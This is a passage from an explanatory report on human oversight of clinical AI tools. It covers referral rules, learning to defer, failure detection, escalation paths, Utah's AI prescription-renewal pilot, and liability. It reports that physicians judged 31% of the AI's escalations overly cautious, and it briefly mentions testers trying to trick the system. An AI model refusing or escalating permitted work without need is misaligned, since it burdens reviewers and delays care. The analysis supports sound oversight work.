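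Calibrating separately for each outcome and level of risk fixed this, raising the figure for patients who died to 90.8%. The software then returned "survives or dies" for 63.7% of all patients. That may accurately reflect the model's limits, but a hospital would have to review almost two-thirds of its cases. Before buying a tool with a conformal guarantee, the hospital should ask for the figure for patients who came to harm and the share of cases the tool leaves undecided.

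Results pooled from several hospitals can mislead in the same way. If the sets contain the right answer for 97% of patients at one hospital and 83% at another of the same size, the average is a reassuring 90%. In a study by You and colleagues, improvements measured across all hospitals together shrank when the researchers examined each hospital separately.

### When is a referral worth its cost?

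Whichever of these methods is used, someone still has to decide how doubtful a case must be before a person should see it. That decision depends on the harm from mistakes and the burden of referrals. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Chow let a classifier reject a case instead of answering, for a fixed penalty, and worked out how errors fall as rejections rise.

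In safety work, a missed danger usually costs far more than a false alarm. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares AI with an emergency doctor's reading of chest X-rays, makes this point about a missed collapsed lung and an unnecessary second check. The rule therefore needs separate costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person is in danger, *M* the cost of missing a danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *R* the cost of a referral. The expected cost of each choice is:

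- treat the case as safe: *pM*
- treat it as dangerous: (1 − *p*)*F*
- refer it: *R*

Referring a case has a lower expected loss than treating it as safe when *R* < *pM*, or *p* > *R*/*M*. It has a lower expected loss than treating the case as dangerous when *R* < (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*. The tool should therefore refer a case when *p* lies between *R*/*M* and 1 − *R*/*F*.

Suppose an emergency service sets *M* = 100, *F* = 5 and *R* = 1, so that missing one emergency counts as being as bad as sending 20 needless ambulances. The tool should then refer callers whose probability of danger is between 1% and 80%.

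| Probability of danger | Cost of the non-urgent queue | Cost of an ambulance | Cost of a referral | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Non-urgent queue |
| 2% | 2 | 4.9 | 1 | Refer |
| 30% | 30 | 3.5 | 1 | Refer |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Ambulance |

A 90% confidence cutoff would send the caller with a 2% risk of death to the non-urgent queue. The rule that weighs the consequences of each decision refers him to a clinician, because that risk justifies the clinician's time.

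Referral is worthwhile only when *R* is fairly low. With these values of *M* and *F*, the two limits meet when *R* is about 4.8, and above that the tool should never refer. *R* includes the danger of waiting as well as staff time, so it can rise sharply on a busy night.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If she misses 20% of real emergencies, the expected loss from a referral is *R* + 0.2*pM*, and the range for referral shrinks to between 1.25% and 16%. Above 16%, it is better to send an ambulance at once than to risk the reviewer missing a real emergency. An organisation that has measured how often its reviewers miss real emergencies can use that figure instead of 20%.

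The rule's main weakness is that *p* is only the tool's own estimate. The rule catches cases where the tool's confidence is low, but a tool can give a confident answer on a case unlike any in its training data. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a model to identify instruments in videos of human gallbladder operations. When the model labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% in familiar videos but 94% in videos of robotic kidney surgery on pigs, where the instruments were different. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns of the same danger when a tumour belongs to a type missing from the training data.

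If an adult triage tool gives a six-year-old a 0.3% probability of danger, the rule will put him in the non-urgent queue. The eligibility rules and unfamiliarity tests therefore have to run before that rule, and any case that fails them should go to a person, whatever probability the tool gives.

### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how uncertain the tool is. But as *MPD²-Router* (2026) notes in its history of this research, passing an uncertain case to a person helps only if that person is likely to do better than the tool. For example, an X-ray that is hard for the software to read may be just as hard for the radiologist.

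In "learning to defer", developers train a system on past cases for which they know the right answer, the tool's answer and the person's answer. The system learns whether the tool or the person handles each kind of case better, and sends new cases accordingly. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) dates the framework to 2018, when researchers proposed it to improve fairness as well as accuracy. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a system that, in theory, reaches the best possible policy for assigning cases. CoDoC (2023) uses a medical AI model's confidence score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or leave the case to the usual clinical process. Its developers reported better accuracy and less work for clinicians in screening.

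More recent results are promising but uneven. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a system for grading liver scarring reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI model was better at diagnosing early scarring, so the system could use the strengths of both.

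*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays, whereas most research of this kind simulates the human's answers. The radiologists were right 91.9% of the time alone and 92.3% with AI guidance, while the AI alone was right 92.0% of the time. The classic form of learning to defer, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, also reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. A version that could also send the case to a radiologist with the AI's suggestion reached 97.5% and deferred 38% of cases.

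The gain is large, but it comes from a small dataset in which the researchers had to treat several radiologists as one reader. A real hospital would have doctors with different strengths, and would need to retrain the system when doctors left.

One version of Sun and colleagues' best system also reached 97.5% using only the name of the condition, and adding image data did not improve on this. Such a system can learn that radiologists are better at one diagnosis and the AI at another, but it would route a knee X-ray the same way as a chest X-ray. Learning to defer divides up the work within a tool's scope, so a hospital still needs other checks for cases outside it.

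### After a change of equipment, hospital or population

Detection often fails just when an organisation needs it, after something about the scanner, the hospital or the patients has changed.

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 unfamiliarity detectors on medical images. In one test, the familiar and unfamiliar tissue images differed mainly in the scanner used. Each detector's score was how often it would rate a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Twenty-three detectors scored between 48% and 60%. The other scored 99%, but its developers designed it to be tuned on examples of unfamiliar images, and it did much worse when the scanner stayed the same and only the type of cell changed.

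On brain scans, several detectors scored above 90% when the scanner or scan setting changed, so their ability to notice changes varies by task. The benchmark measured whether detectors noticed a change, and some of the changes they missed may have been harmless. A hospital still cannot assume that its software will notice a new scanner, but the purchasing department can simply tell whoever is responsible for the tool.

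In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) looked for actual failures of a tool already in use to outline the liver on scans. Checks based on the tool's own confidence caught 15% to 54% of failures at the researchers' hospital and 0% to 40% on scans from elsewhere. The best check flagged scans where outlines from five versions of the tool disagreed, and it caught every failure in both groups.

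There were only 18 failures, 5 of them on the outside scans, so the perfect result could partly be luck. The successful check also flagged 12% of the good outlines at the researchers' hospital and 23% of those from elsewhere, or about four good outlines for every failure. That is a reasonable number of false alarms for a task where a radiologist can check an outline at a glance.

A tool can fail on a new population even when the patients seem similar to those it was developed on. Dam and colleagues took models from two Dutch hospitals that predict whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within a week, and applied them to patients at a third. Among the third hospital's cardiac surgery patients, 2.2% died or returned. The model from a hospital that does no cardiac surgery predicted 6.0%, an error that is easy to understand. But the model from a hospital with many cardiac surgery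 patients was further off, predicting 8.5%.

A test for unfamiliar cases would not reliably have caught that second error, because the model had learned from thousands of cardiac patients. These patients did worse at one hospital than at the other. The researchers had deliberately left the models unadjusted, and a hospital could correct the predictions with its own records. To do that, it needs to compare predicted and actual outcomes for each large group of patients before staff rely on the tool.

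Without such a comparison, a tool can fail throughout its intended population. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At a large academic hospital, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all admissions. Those patients were within the tool's stated scope, so no eligibility rule would have excluded them.

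### What staff notice that software cannot

Software can test only the data it receives, and it often uses only part of that data. Some images in Gutbrod and colleagues' surgery videos contained smoke from burned tissue, and people had already labelled them as smoky. Several detectors still did poorly on the images with moderate smoke, probably because the model had learned to focus on instruments and ignore the background.

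A nurse can notice things that are never entered into the computer. The readings may belong to the patient in the next bed. A patient may have taken a tablet that slows his pulse and hides how ill he is, or he may have answered questions through a daughter who changed what he said. The nurse may also know that a colleague is using the ranking to decide who goes home, which no test of the patient's data would reveal.

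Staff can also recognise an illness that the tool handles badly even when the patient meets every condition for its use, as with motor neurone disease in Australia. For this to help, they need a short list of warning signs and a button that says "this tool does not fit this patient". The button should not require proof, because a nurse who must first identify the faulty input will give up on many of the cases where she is right.

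People are worse than software at routine checks. A tired nurse may not notice that a patient turns 16 next week, or that a blood pressure reading is four hours old. It makes sense to have the software check dates, ranges and blank fields, and to ask staff only about what it cannot check. If staff have to answer 15 scope questions for every patient, they will soon answer "no" to all of them without reading.

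### How use drifts beyond the scope

A tool that fitted its scope on the first day may not fit it two years later, sometimes because the hospital's practices have changed. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes how such changes alter what staff record and when, which can undermine a model trained on the old pattern. Suppose doctors once ordered a lactate test only for patients who worried them, and a model learned to associate having the test with higher risk. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, the model may overrate the risk of healthy patients, even though their records are complete and their values are normal.

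Staff sometimes find new uses for a tool. COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, began as an aid to corrections officials, but judges later used it in sentencing. In a hospital, a manager might notice that the emergency ranking predicts who will need a bed and start using it to plan discharges. Each new use can seem sensible to the person who starts it, and nobody decides to extend the tool's scope.

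Bennett and colleagues warn that a cutoff chosen for one version of the tool may also work less well after an update. The hospital may then have to find new examples of failure and reset the cutoff, which is slow when failures are rare. The researchers needed 400 labelled scans, 52 of them failures, to set their original cutoffs.

An organisation can detect much of this drift by comparing the tool's monthly logs with its scope statement. The useful figures are the number of requests from each ward and type of user, the patients' ages, the share of missing readings, and how often the checks flag a case. If 1% of requests came from outside the emergency department in January and 12% do in June, staff are using the tool for something new. A named person should then either block the new use or test it properly and rewrite the scope. That person should also investigate any sudden fall in flags,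 because a check may have stopped working.

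## Where should an out-of-scope case go, and what happens while it waits?

An out-of-scope case should go to a named person with the expertise and authority to decide it. Until that person decides, staff need a safe course of action that does not depend on the tool. If the rule is only "refer to a senior colleague", a nurse has to work out which colleague to call, how long to wait, and what to do with the patient in the meantime.

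### The parts of an escalation path

Suppose a six-year-old boy arrives at an emergency department whose triage tool covers only patients aged 16 or over. The table lists what the department's escalation rule must specify, with an invented example for each item.

| Part | What the rule settles | For the boy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who or what may start an escalation | The software's age check, any member of staff, or his mother |
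| Receiver | Who takes the case, and who is the deputy | The senior children's nurse on shift, then the emergency consultant |
| Material | What the receiver gets | His age, his readings and their times, his mother's account, and the reason the tool does not fit |
| Authority | What the receiver may decide alone | His place in the queue, his tests and his bed |
| Time limit | How soon she must answer and decide | An answer within 5 minutes, a decision within 15 |
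| Interim action | What staff do until then | A nurse assesses him with the children's chart and stays nearby |
| No answer | What happens when the limit passes | The nurse calls the consultant and moves him to the front of the queue |
| Feedback | How the result changes the tool or its scope | The person responsible for the tool finds out whether the age check worked |

The boy's mother should be able to trigger an escalation because she knows how he normally behaves. Whoever receives the case needs knowledge that the first reviewer lacks, so a children's nurse is a better choice than a more senior nurse who treats only adults. That person also has to be available quickly. Australia's planned route for aged care, which ends with the head of the health department, could not work for a case that someone has to decide in minutes.

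The time limit should have two parts, one for answering and one for deciding, because a receiver can pick up the phone quickly and still take an hour to decide. Both should be based on how fast the harm could happen. If the department cannot meet them with its present staff, it should change the staffing or stop using the tool for some patients, since a longer limit would not make the boy any safer.

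Silence should never count as approval. If software releases the tool's recommendation when nobody has replied within 30 minutes, unreviewed recommendations will go through when reviewers are busiest. The nurse beside the patient also needs written permission to act when the receiver and deputy are both unavailable. Otherwise she may keep calling them instead of acting, because she fears blame for exceeding her role.

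### Escalating confident answers

It can be right for a tool to pass a case to a person even when it reports high confidence. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system in which several language models act as nurses, physicians and specialists. Each model, or "agent", reads a case and reports the risk (low, medium, high or critical), its confidence in that assessment from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and whether to escalate. Any one agent can trigger escalation to the next tier, and the system can also request a human clinician.

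The system often requested human review even when agents were highly confident. In most of the requests where confidence was above 90%, it had rated the risk as high or critical. This makes sense because an agent can be almost certain that a case is dangerous.

A higher tier may also reject an escalation and return the case with feedback. That saves work but would be risky in a hospital. If a consultant refuses the boy's case, the boy goes back to a nurse who has already said she cannot judge it. Whoever receives the case should decide it even if they think the escalation was unnecessary, and raise the matter with the nurse later.

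Kim and colleagues tested the system on safety benchmarks, not on patients in a working service. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised its accuracy at medical triage from 40% to 60%. That is a large gain, but the system was still wrong in two cases out of five, so it is not ready to direct real patients.

### Which cases reach a physician in Utah

Utah has been testing an escalation path on real patients since January 2026. The state waived some licensing rules so that Doctronic's AI system could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI may not renew prescriptions for controlled substances, start a new drug, or change a dose.

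The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It passes the case to a physician if:

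- the records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines or is too complex
- pieces of information conflict
- her condition suggests a complication from the drug
- she or her pharmacist asks for a physician

Letting the pharmacist escalate is sensible. The company labels each AI renewal, so the pharmacist knows that the patient may not have spoken to a doctor. She may also remember that the patient looked unwell last week.

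The route worked for one early user, a reporter. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes how the system refused the reporter's normally eligible refill and transferred the request to a doctor by video. The reporter had recently refilled the prescription and turned the new one down.

Some patients have no such route. Under the agreement, if the system cannot read the label or match the patient's name to it, it only apologises and gives an email address for technical support. A woman with a smudged label and two blood-pressure tablets left needs a clinician or pharmacist more than technical support. She can ask for a physician at any point, but she has to know she can and think to ask.

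The agreement also promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases but sets no limit in minutes or hours. It does not provide a short-term supply of tablets for patients who are waiting. The company will start measuring the time from request to renewal only in the third phase of the pilot.

### How long physicians check every renewal

Under the agreement, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every AI decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter.

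Press reports described a stricter first phase than the signed agreement does. Axios and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* repeated a Politico report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford's summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. The company may have chosen to do more than it promised.

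The difference matters for the less common drugs. With about 190 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, so physicians could finish the first phase without seeing any renewals of some drugs. The agreement lists at least nine drug classes, so a count of 250 for each class would require at least 2,250 reviews, including some in classes that few patients use. An organisation that phases out advance review should count cases separately for each kind of decision and keep reviewing the rare kinds.

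Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will then sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began.

### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

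For every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that the first physician was not ready to approve. Without advance review, those renewals would have gone straight to a pharmacy.

A second physician reviewed these disputed cases and often agreed with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. But there is no report of a second physician checking any of the renewals that the first had approved, so the extra review could only raise the rate.

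The physicians also judged each renewal from the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient about fainting, both doctors might approve the renewal without that information. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This is reassuring about the AI's reasoning but is little evidence that it asked the right questions.

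All of these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. The company had rated every disagreement between its system and its clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

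### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, spot a side effect or notice that a drug has stopped working, and that patients who skip this review can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

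The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care. This answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later ones, in which physicians review prescriptions only after they are issued or not at all.

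The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. It wants evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, whether it wrongly approves or denies refills, and whether some groups of patients fare worse. This is fair because physicians who accepted the AI's recommendations too readily would also agree with it often.

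Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It has also approved newer pilots with similar stages. Nolla Health's system, which prescribes acne creams, needs advance review for its first 100 patients, weekly review for the next 400, and then a monthly check of at least 10%. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee those reviews. August AI's refill system is limited to stable adults and screens them for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, which is safer than moving to the next stage based on patient numbers alone.

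### What the receiver should see

The person who takes over a case needs enough information to decide it without starting again. Gaube and colleagues say that handover is one way oversight can reduce harm, but that it is safe only if the person taking over understands the situation. For the boy in the emergency department, that person needs his readings and the time of each one, his mother's account, and what staff have already done.

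Original records are better than the tool's summary, which leaves out whatever the tool missed. A physician who can open the patient's health record may find a kidney test that the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Utah's pilot should require access to the patient's existing record, and the state's slides list better use of such records among its improvements.

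It is less clear whether the person who receives the case should see the tool's output. The output is weak evidence because the case is outside the tool's scope, but it can still sway her. The nursing students at Ohio State followed misleading predictions even when they could see the vital signs. If the children's nurse reads "0.3% risk" before she sees the boy, she may take his fast breathing less seriously.

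One argument for showing the tool's output is that it could contain a real warning, and an expert may be able to tell which part still applies. Someone also has to look at the output eventually to find out what went wrong.

The best compromise is usually to hide the tool's output until the receiver has recorded a provisional decision, and then show it. Veterinary radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing an AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. That is a loss when the tool is good at the task, but a much smaller one when the case is outside its scope. The receiver should also see the first reviewer's opinion only after recording a provisional decision, but should have the facts that reviewer collected from the start.

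The receiver needs to know at once about any action already taken because of the tool's output. If the tool has sent an ambulance or cancelled a visit, hiding that could lead her to a dangerous decision. An alarm that calls for immediate treatment also should not wait for her provisional answer.

### What to do while the case waits

An organisation has two main options while a case waits. Staff can go back to the procedure they used before the tool existed, or they can treat the person as having the highest risk that the known facts make plausible.

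The old procedure is familiar and its weaknesses are at least partly known. In the boy's case, a children's triage chart is better than the adult tool or a guess. But the organisation has to keep the procedure usable. Staff who joined after the tool arrived may never have used the chart, and managers may have cut the posts it depended on. A hospital that names the old procedure as its fallback should have staff practise it several times a year and keep paper copies in case the computers fail.

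Treating the case as the highest plausible risk gives the person the most protection, and staff need no special skill to do it. But it takes help away from other people. An ambulance waiting outside the house of a man with indigestion cannot go to a woman with a stroke. The extra protection can also itself cause harm, as the police response at Kenwood High School shows.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 out-of-scope callers are in danger. Sending everyone an ambulance would reach all five but mean 95 needless trips. If the old telephone questions would identify four of the five and lead to 20 needless trips, the old procedure would miss one emergency but avoid 75 needless trips. That is the better choice if the service considers one missed emergency as bad as 20 needless trips, the weighting used in the previous section. The service should send everyone an ambulance if it considers a miss as bad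 as 100 needless trips.

That calculation holds only if ambulances are available. On a night when none is free, 95 needless trips could lead to several deaths, so a service may need a different interim action when it is short of vehicles. It should write that action down beforehand so that a tired supervisor does not have to devise one overnight.

Sometimes neither continuing a drug nor stopping it is safe while a case waits. Apixaban, a blood thinner on Utah's list, prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. If a patient's renewal is in doubt because she reports black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding, continuing the drug could be dangerous, but stopping it without advice could lead to a stroke. Because no interim action can cover both risks for long, the rule should send her to a clinician immediately rather than to a queue with a limit of several hours.

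When a recommendation would take away something a person already has, the safest interim action is often to change nothing. For example, home care visits can continue until someone decides the case. The agency pays for a few visits that may be unnecessary, which also gives it a reason to decide quickly.

### Alerts that changed little in Copenhagen

Warning a trained person does not guarantee that she will act differently. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that followed emergency calls in Copenhagen and flagged possible cardiac arrests. Fast recognition matters because the call-taker can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

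The software flagged 5,242 calls, and the trial randomised whether the call-taker saw the alert. Later records confirmed a cardiac arrest in 654 of the calls. Call-takers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial does not rule out a modest benefit, because the counts are compatible with recognition being between about 2 percentage points lower and 7 points higher with alerts.

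Call-takers had already recognised nine out of ten of these arrests, so the alerts could add little. Seven out of eight flagged calls were not confirmed arrests, which gave call-takers some reason to trust their own impression over the alert. The tool also did not explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* An explanation might have helped, though explanations have a poor record of helping people reject wrong advice.

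*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, still describes machine learning as having clear potential to reduce the share of cardiac arrests that go unrecognised in the first emergency call, which it puts at up to 25%. The review cites a retrospective analysis of 108,607 Copenhagen calls, published before the trial. An analysis of past calls can show what the software is able to detect but not whether a call-taker will act on an alert, so the trial is better evidence on that point.

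The alerts went to the person already handling the call, who still made the decision. An emergency service could try a stronger alert, such as one that requires her to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally or one that brings a second clinician onto the line. The trial tested neither, and bringing in a second clinician for every alert would have caused about seven unnecessary interruptions for each confirmed arrest.

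### How many reviewers a time limit needs

A time limit is realistic only if there are enough reviewers to meet it. Suppose a service receives two escalations an hour and each takes 25 minutes on average to review. Even though one reviewer would have only 50 minutes of work per hour, cases would wait about two hours on average before she started them.

Cases wait so long because they arrive at random and some take much longer than others. Three may come in within ten minutes, and the reviewer has only ten spare minutes an hour to clear the backlog. In the standard model of such a queue, λ is the number of cases that arrive each hour and μ is the number that one reviewer can finish in an hour. Here λ = 2 and μ = 60/25 = 2.4. The reviewer is busy for λ/μ = 83% of the time, and the average wait is:

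(λ/μ) ÷ (μ − λ) = 0.83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 2.1 hours

When two reviewers share one queue, only about 24.5% of new cases arrive while both are busy. Together they can finish 4.8 cases an hour, so the average wait falls to 0.245 ÷ (4.8 − 2) ≈ 0.09 hours, or about five minutes.

| Reviewers | Average wait | Cases that wait more than 15 minutes | Share of time each reviewer is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 125 minutes | 75% | 83% |
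| Two | 5 minutes | 12% | 42% |
| Three | Under 1 minute | 2% | 28% |

These are long-run averages, so a service that starts each morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits for the first few hours. Handling times may also vary less than the model assumes, but even if every case took exactly 25 minutes, cases would still wait about an hour on average with a single reviewer.

With one reviewer, a service that promises to start every case within 15 minutes would therefore break that promise three times out of four. A second reviewer makes the limit believable, although one case in eight would still miss it. Those cases need the interim action and a deputy. Waits stay short because each of the two reviewers is free more than half the time. Managers may object to this idle time, but reviewers can fill it with work they can drop at once, such as auditing old cases.

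The wait also depends heavily on the number of escalations. If a cautious manager lowers the threshold and escalations rise from two an hour to three, the average wait with two reviewers would rise from five minutes to 16. At four an hour, it would be 57 minutes. With only one reviewer, three escalations an hour would make the queue grow until someone intervened.

Unnecessary escalations therefore put other patients at risk, even when each one looks like harmless caution. They also encourage reviewers to hurry and to expect the next one to be unnecessary too. In Utah, physicians considered fewer than a third of escalations overly cautious, which is acceptable for a new system. If nine out of ten were unnecessary, reviewers might begin to approve them without reading them.

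It is better to review the most dangerous cases first and find out what causes most of the unnecessary ones than to tell staff to escalate less, because staff cannot know which cases will turn out to be harmless. If half of the unnecessary cases come from one faulty blood-pressure monitor, replacing it will shorten the wait for everyone.

### How the result should change the tool

Each finished escalation gives the organisation information about the tool. The receiver can record whether the scope statement was unclear, a check failed, or the tool handled an eligible person badly. Someone then has to review many cases together, because one odd case may not indicate a fault, but five similar ones probably do.

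Removing two drugs from Utah's list narrowed the tool's scope, but there can also be pressure to let it approve more. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the escalations that physicians found overly cautious. The state's policy office, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

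A physician sees every case the AI escalates, so unnecessary escalations are easy to find. Once advance review has ended, cases the AI should have escalated but did not are harder to find, because a monthly sample of 5 to 10% can easily miss rare mistakes. If a company tunes the system using only the mistakes that are easy to find, the system will become steadily less cautious.

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after it has been adopted and faces less scrutiny than it did at first. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes if the system proves safe. An organisation can guard against scope creep by letting anyone narrow a tool's scope at once, but requiring new tests and a new period of advance review for any cases added.

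### A sample rule for a home-visit service

Alder Valley Home Visits is an invented service whose nurses see adults at home. Each morning, software recommends which visits to keep, shorten or postpone. Two duty clinicians share the escalated cases. The service's rule fits on one page:

1. The tool may not shorten or postpone a visit for anyone who left hospital in the past 14 days, is pregnant, receives end-of-life care, or has no recorded readings from the past week. If any of these answers is unknown, treat it as "yes". The software sends these cases to the duty clinicians.
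2. Any nurse, carer, client or relative may also escalate a case, by pressing "does not fit" or ringing the duty line. Nobody has to prove that the tool is wrong.
3. If the client may be in immediate danger, call an ambulance first and escalate afterwards.
4. Send the care plan, the latest readings with their times, the last visitor's notes, what the client or relative said, the reason for escalating, and anything staff have already done. The software hides the tool's recommendation until the clinician has entered a provisional decision.
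5. A duty clinician answers within 15 minutes and decides within 60. She takes the most dangerous case first.
6. She may keep, lengthen or add a visit, or send a doctor, without anyone's approval. She may shorten or postpone a visit only after speaking to the client or to someone who has seen the client that day. She may not return a case undecided.
7. Until she decides, the planned visit goes ahead in full. If the client has a new symptom, the nearest free nurse rings at once and visits next.
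8. If neither duty clinician answers within 15 minutes, the phone system rings the on-call manager. If the manager does not answer within 5 more minutes, the person who escalated the case may send a nurse. Silence never approves a shorter or later visit.
9. The clinician records her decision, her reason, the times, and whether the fault lay in the tool, its scope or this rule. She tells the person who escalated the case what she decided.
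10. The clinical lead reads every escalation each Friday. One serious near miss, or three similar cases in a month, stops the tool for that group of clients until she has tested it again.
11. If more than 15% of cases in a week wait longer than 15 minutes, the manager adds a clinician or stops using the tool for some clients the following week.

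## Who answers for harm after a human has reviewed the recommendation?

If an Alder Valley client falls after a duty clinician approves a shorter visit, the family might sue the clinician, the agency or the software company. The clinician is liable if her decision fell below the standard of a competent professional. The agency can be liable as her employer and for its own failings, such as giving her too many cases. The software company may be liable if its product was defective. A court can hold more than one of them responsible for the same injury.

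A review requirement tends to move responsibility towards the clinician. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that a person's share of responsibility grows with her involvement in the decision, and that a duty of oversight implicitly gives her some responsibility. If the software shortened visits by itself, a court would look only at the agency and the software company. If a clinician has to approve each change, both can argue that she is partly responsible.

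### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose an AI tool recommends that an oncologist give a woman with ovarian cancer five times the standard dose of a drug. The oncologist agrees, and the dose harms the patient. The oncologist could be liable for accepting such an unusual dose, the hospital for relying on the tool, and the tool's developer for the recommendation.

Suppose an AI tool flags bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, but the radiologist dismisses the flag as a false alarm, and the delay in treatment harms the patient. Because the tool was right, the patient has little basis for a claim against its maker, which leaves the radiologist and the hospital to answer for the harm. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a tool therefore has fewer parties to share the blame with than one who wrongly follows it.

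A doctor could be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for disregarding a right one, but the law on both cases is unsettled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, explains that negligence depends on customary care, and using AI is not yet customary. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision. If accurate tools become standard, doctors may also face claims for not using them.

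### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame for failures they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, while designers and managers attract less attention.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so operators relied on another reading, which misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring faults and the control room was badly designed.

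Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The pilots were therefore the only part of the system that could count as having failed. A hospital could create the same problem if it approves a triage tool on the condition that a nurse checks its output, but doesn't test whether the nurse can.

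Elish's argument is about public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and investigators traced the fault to the software.

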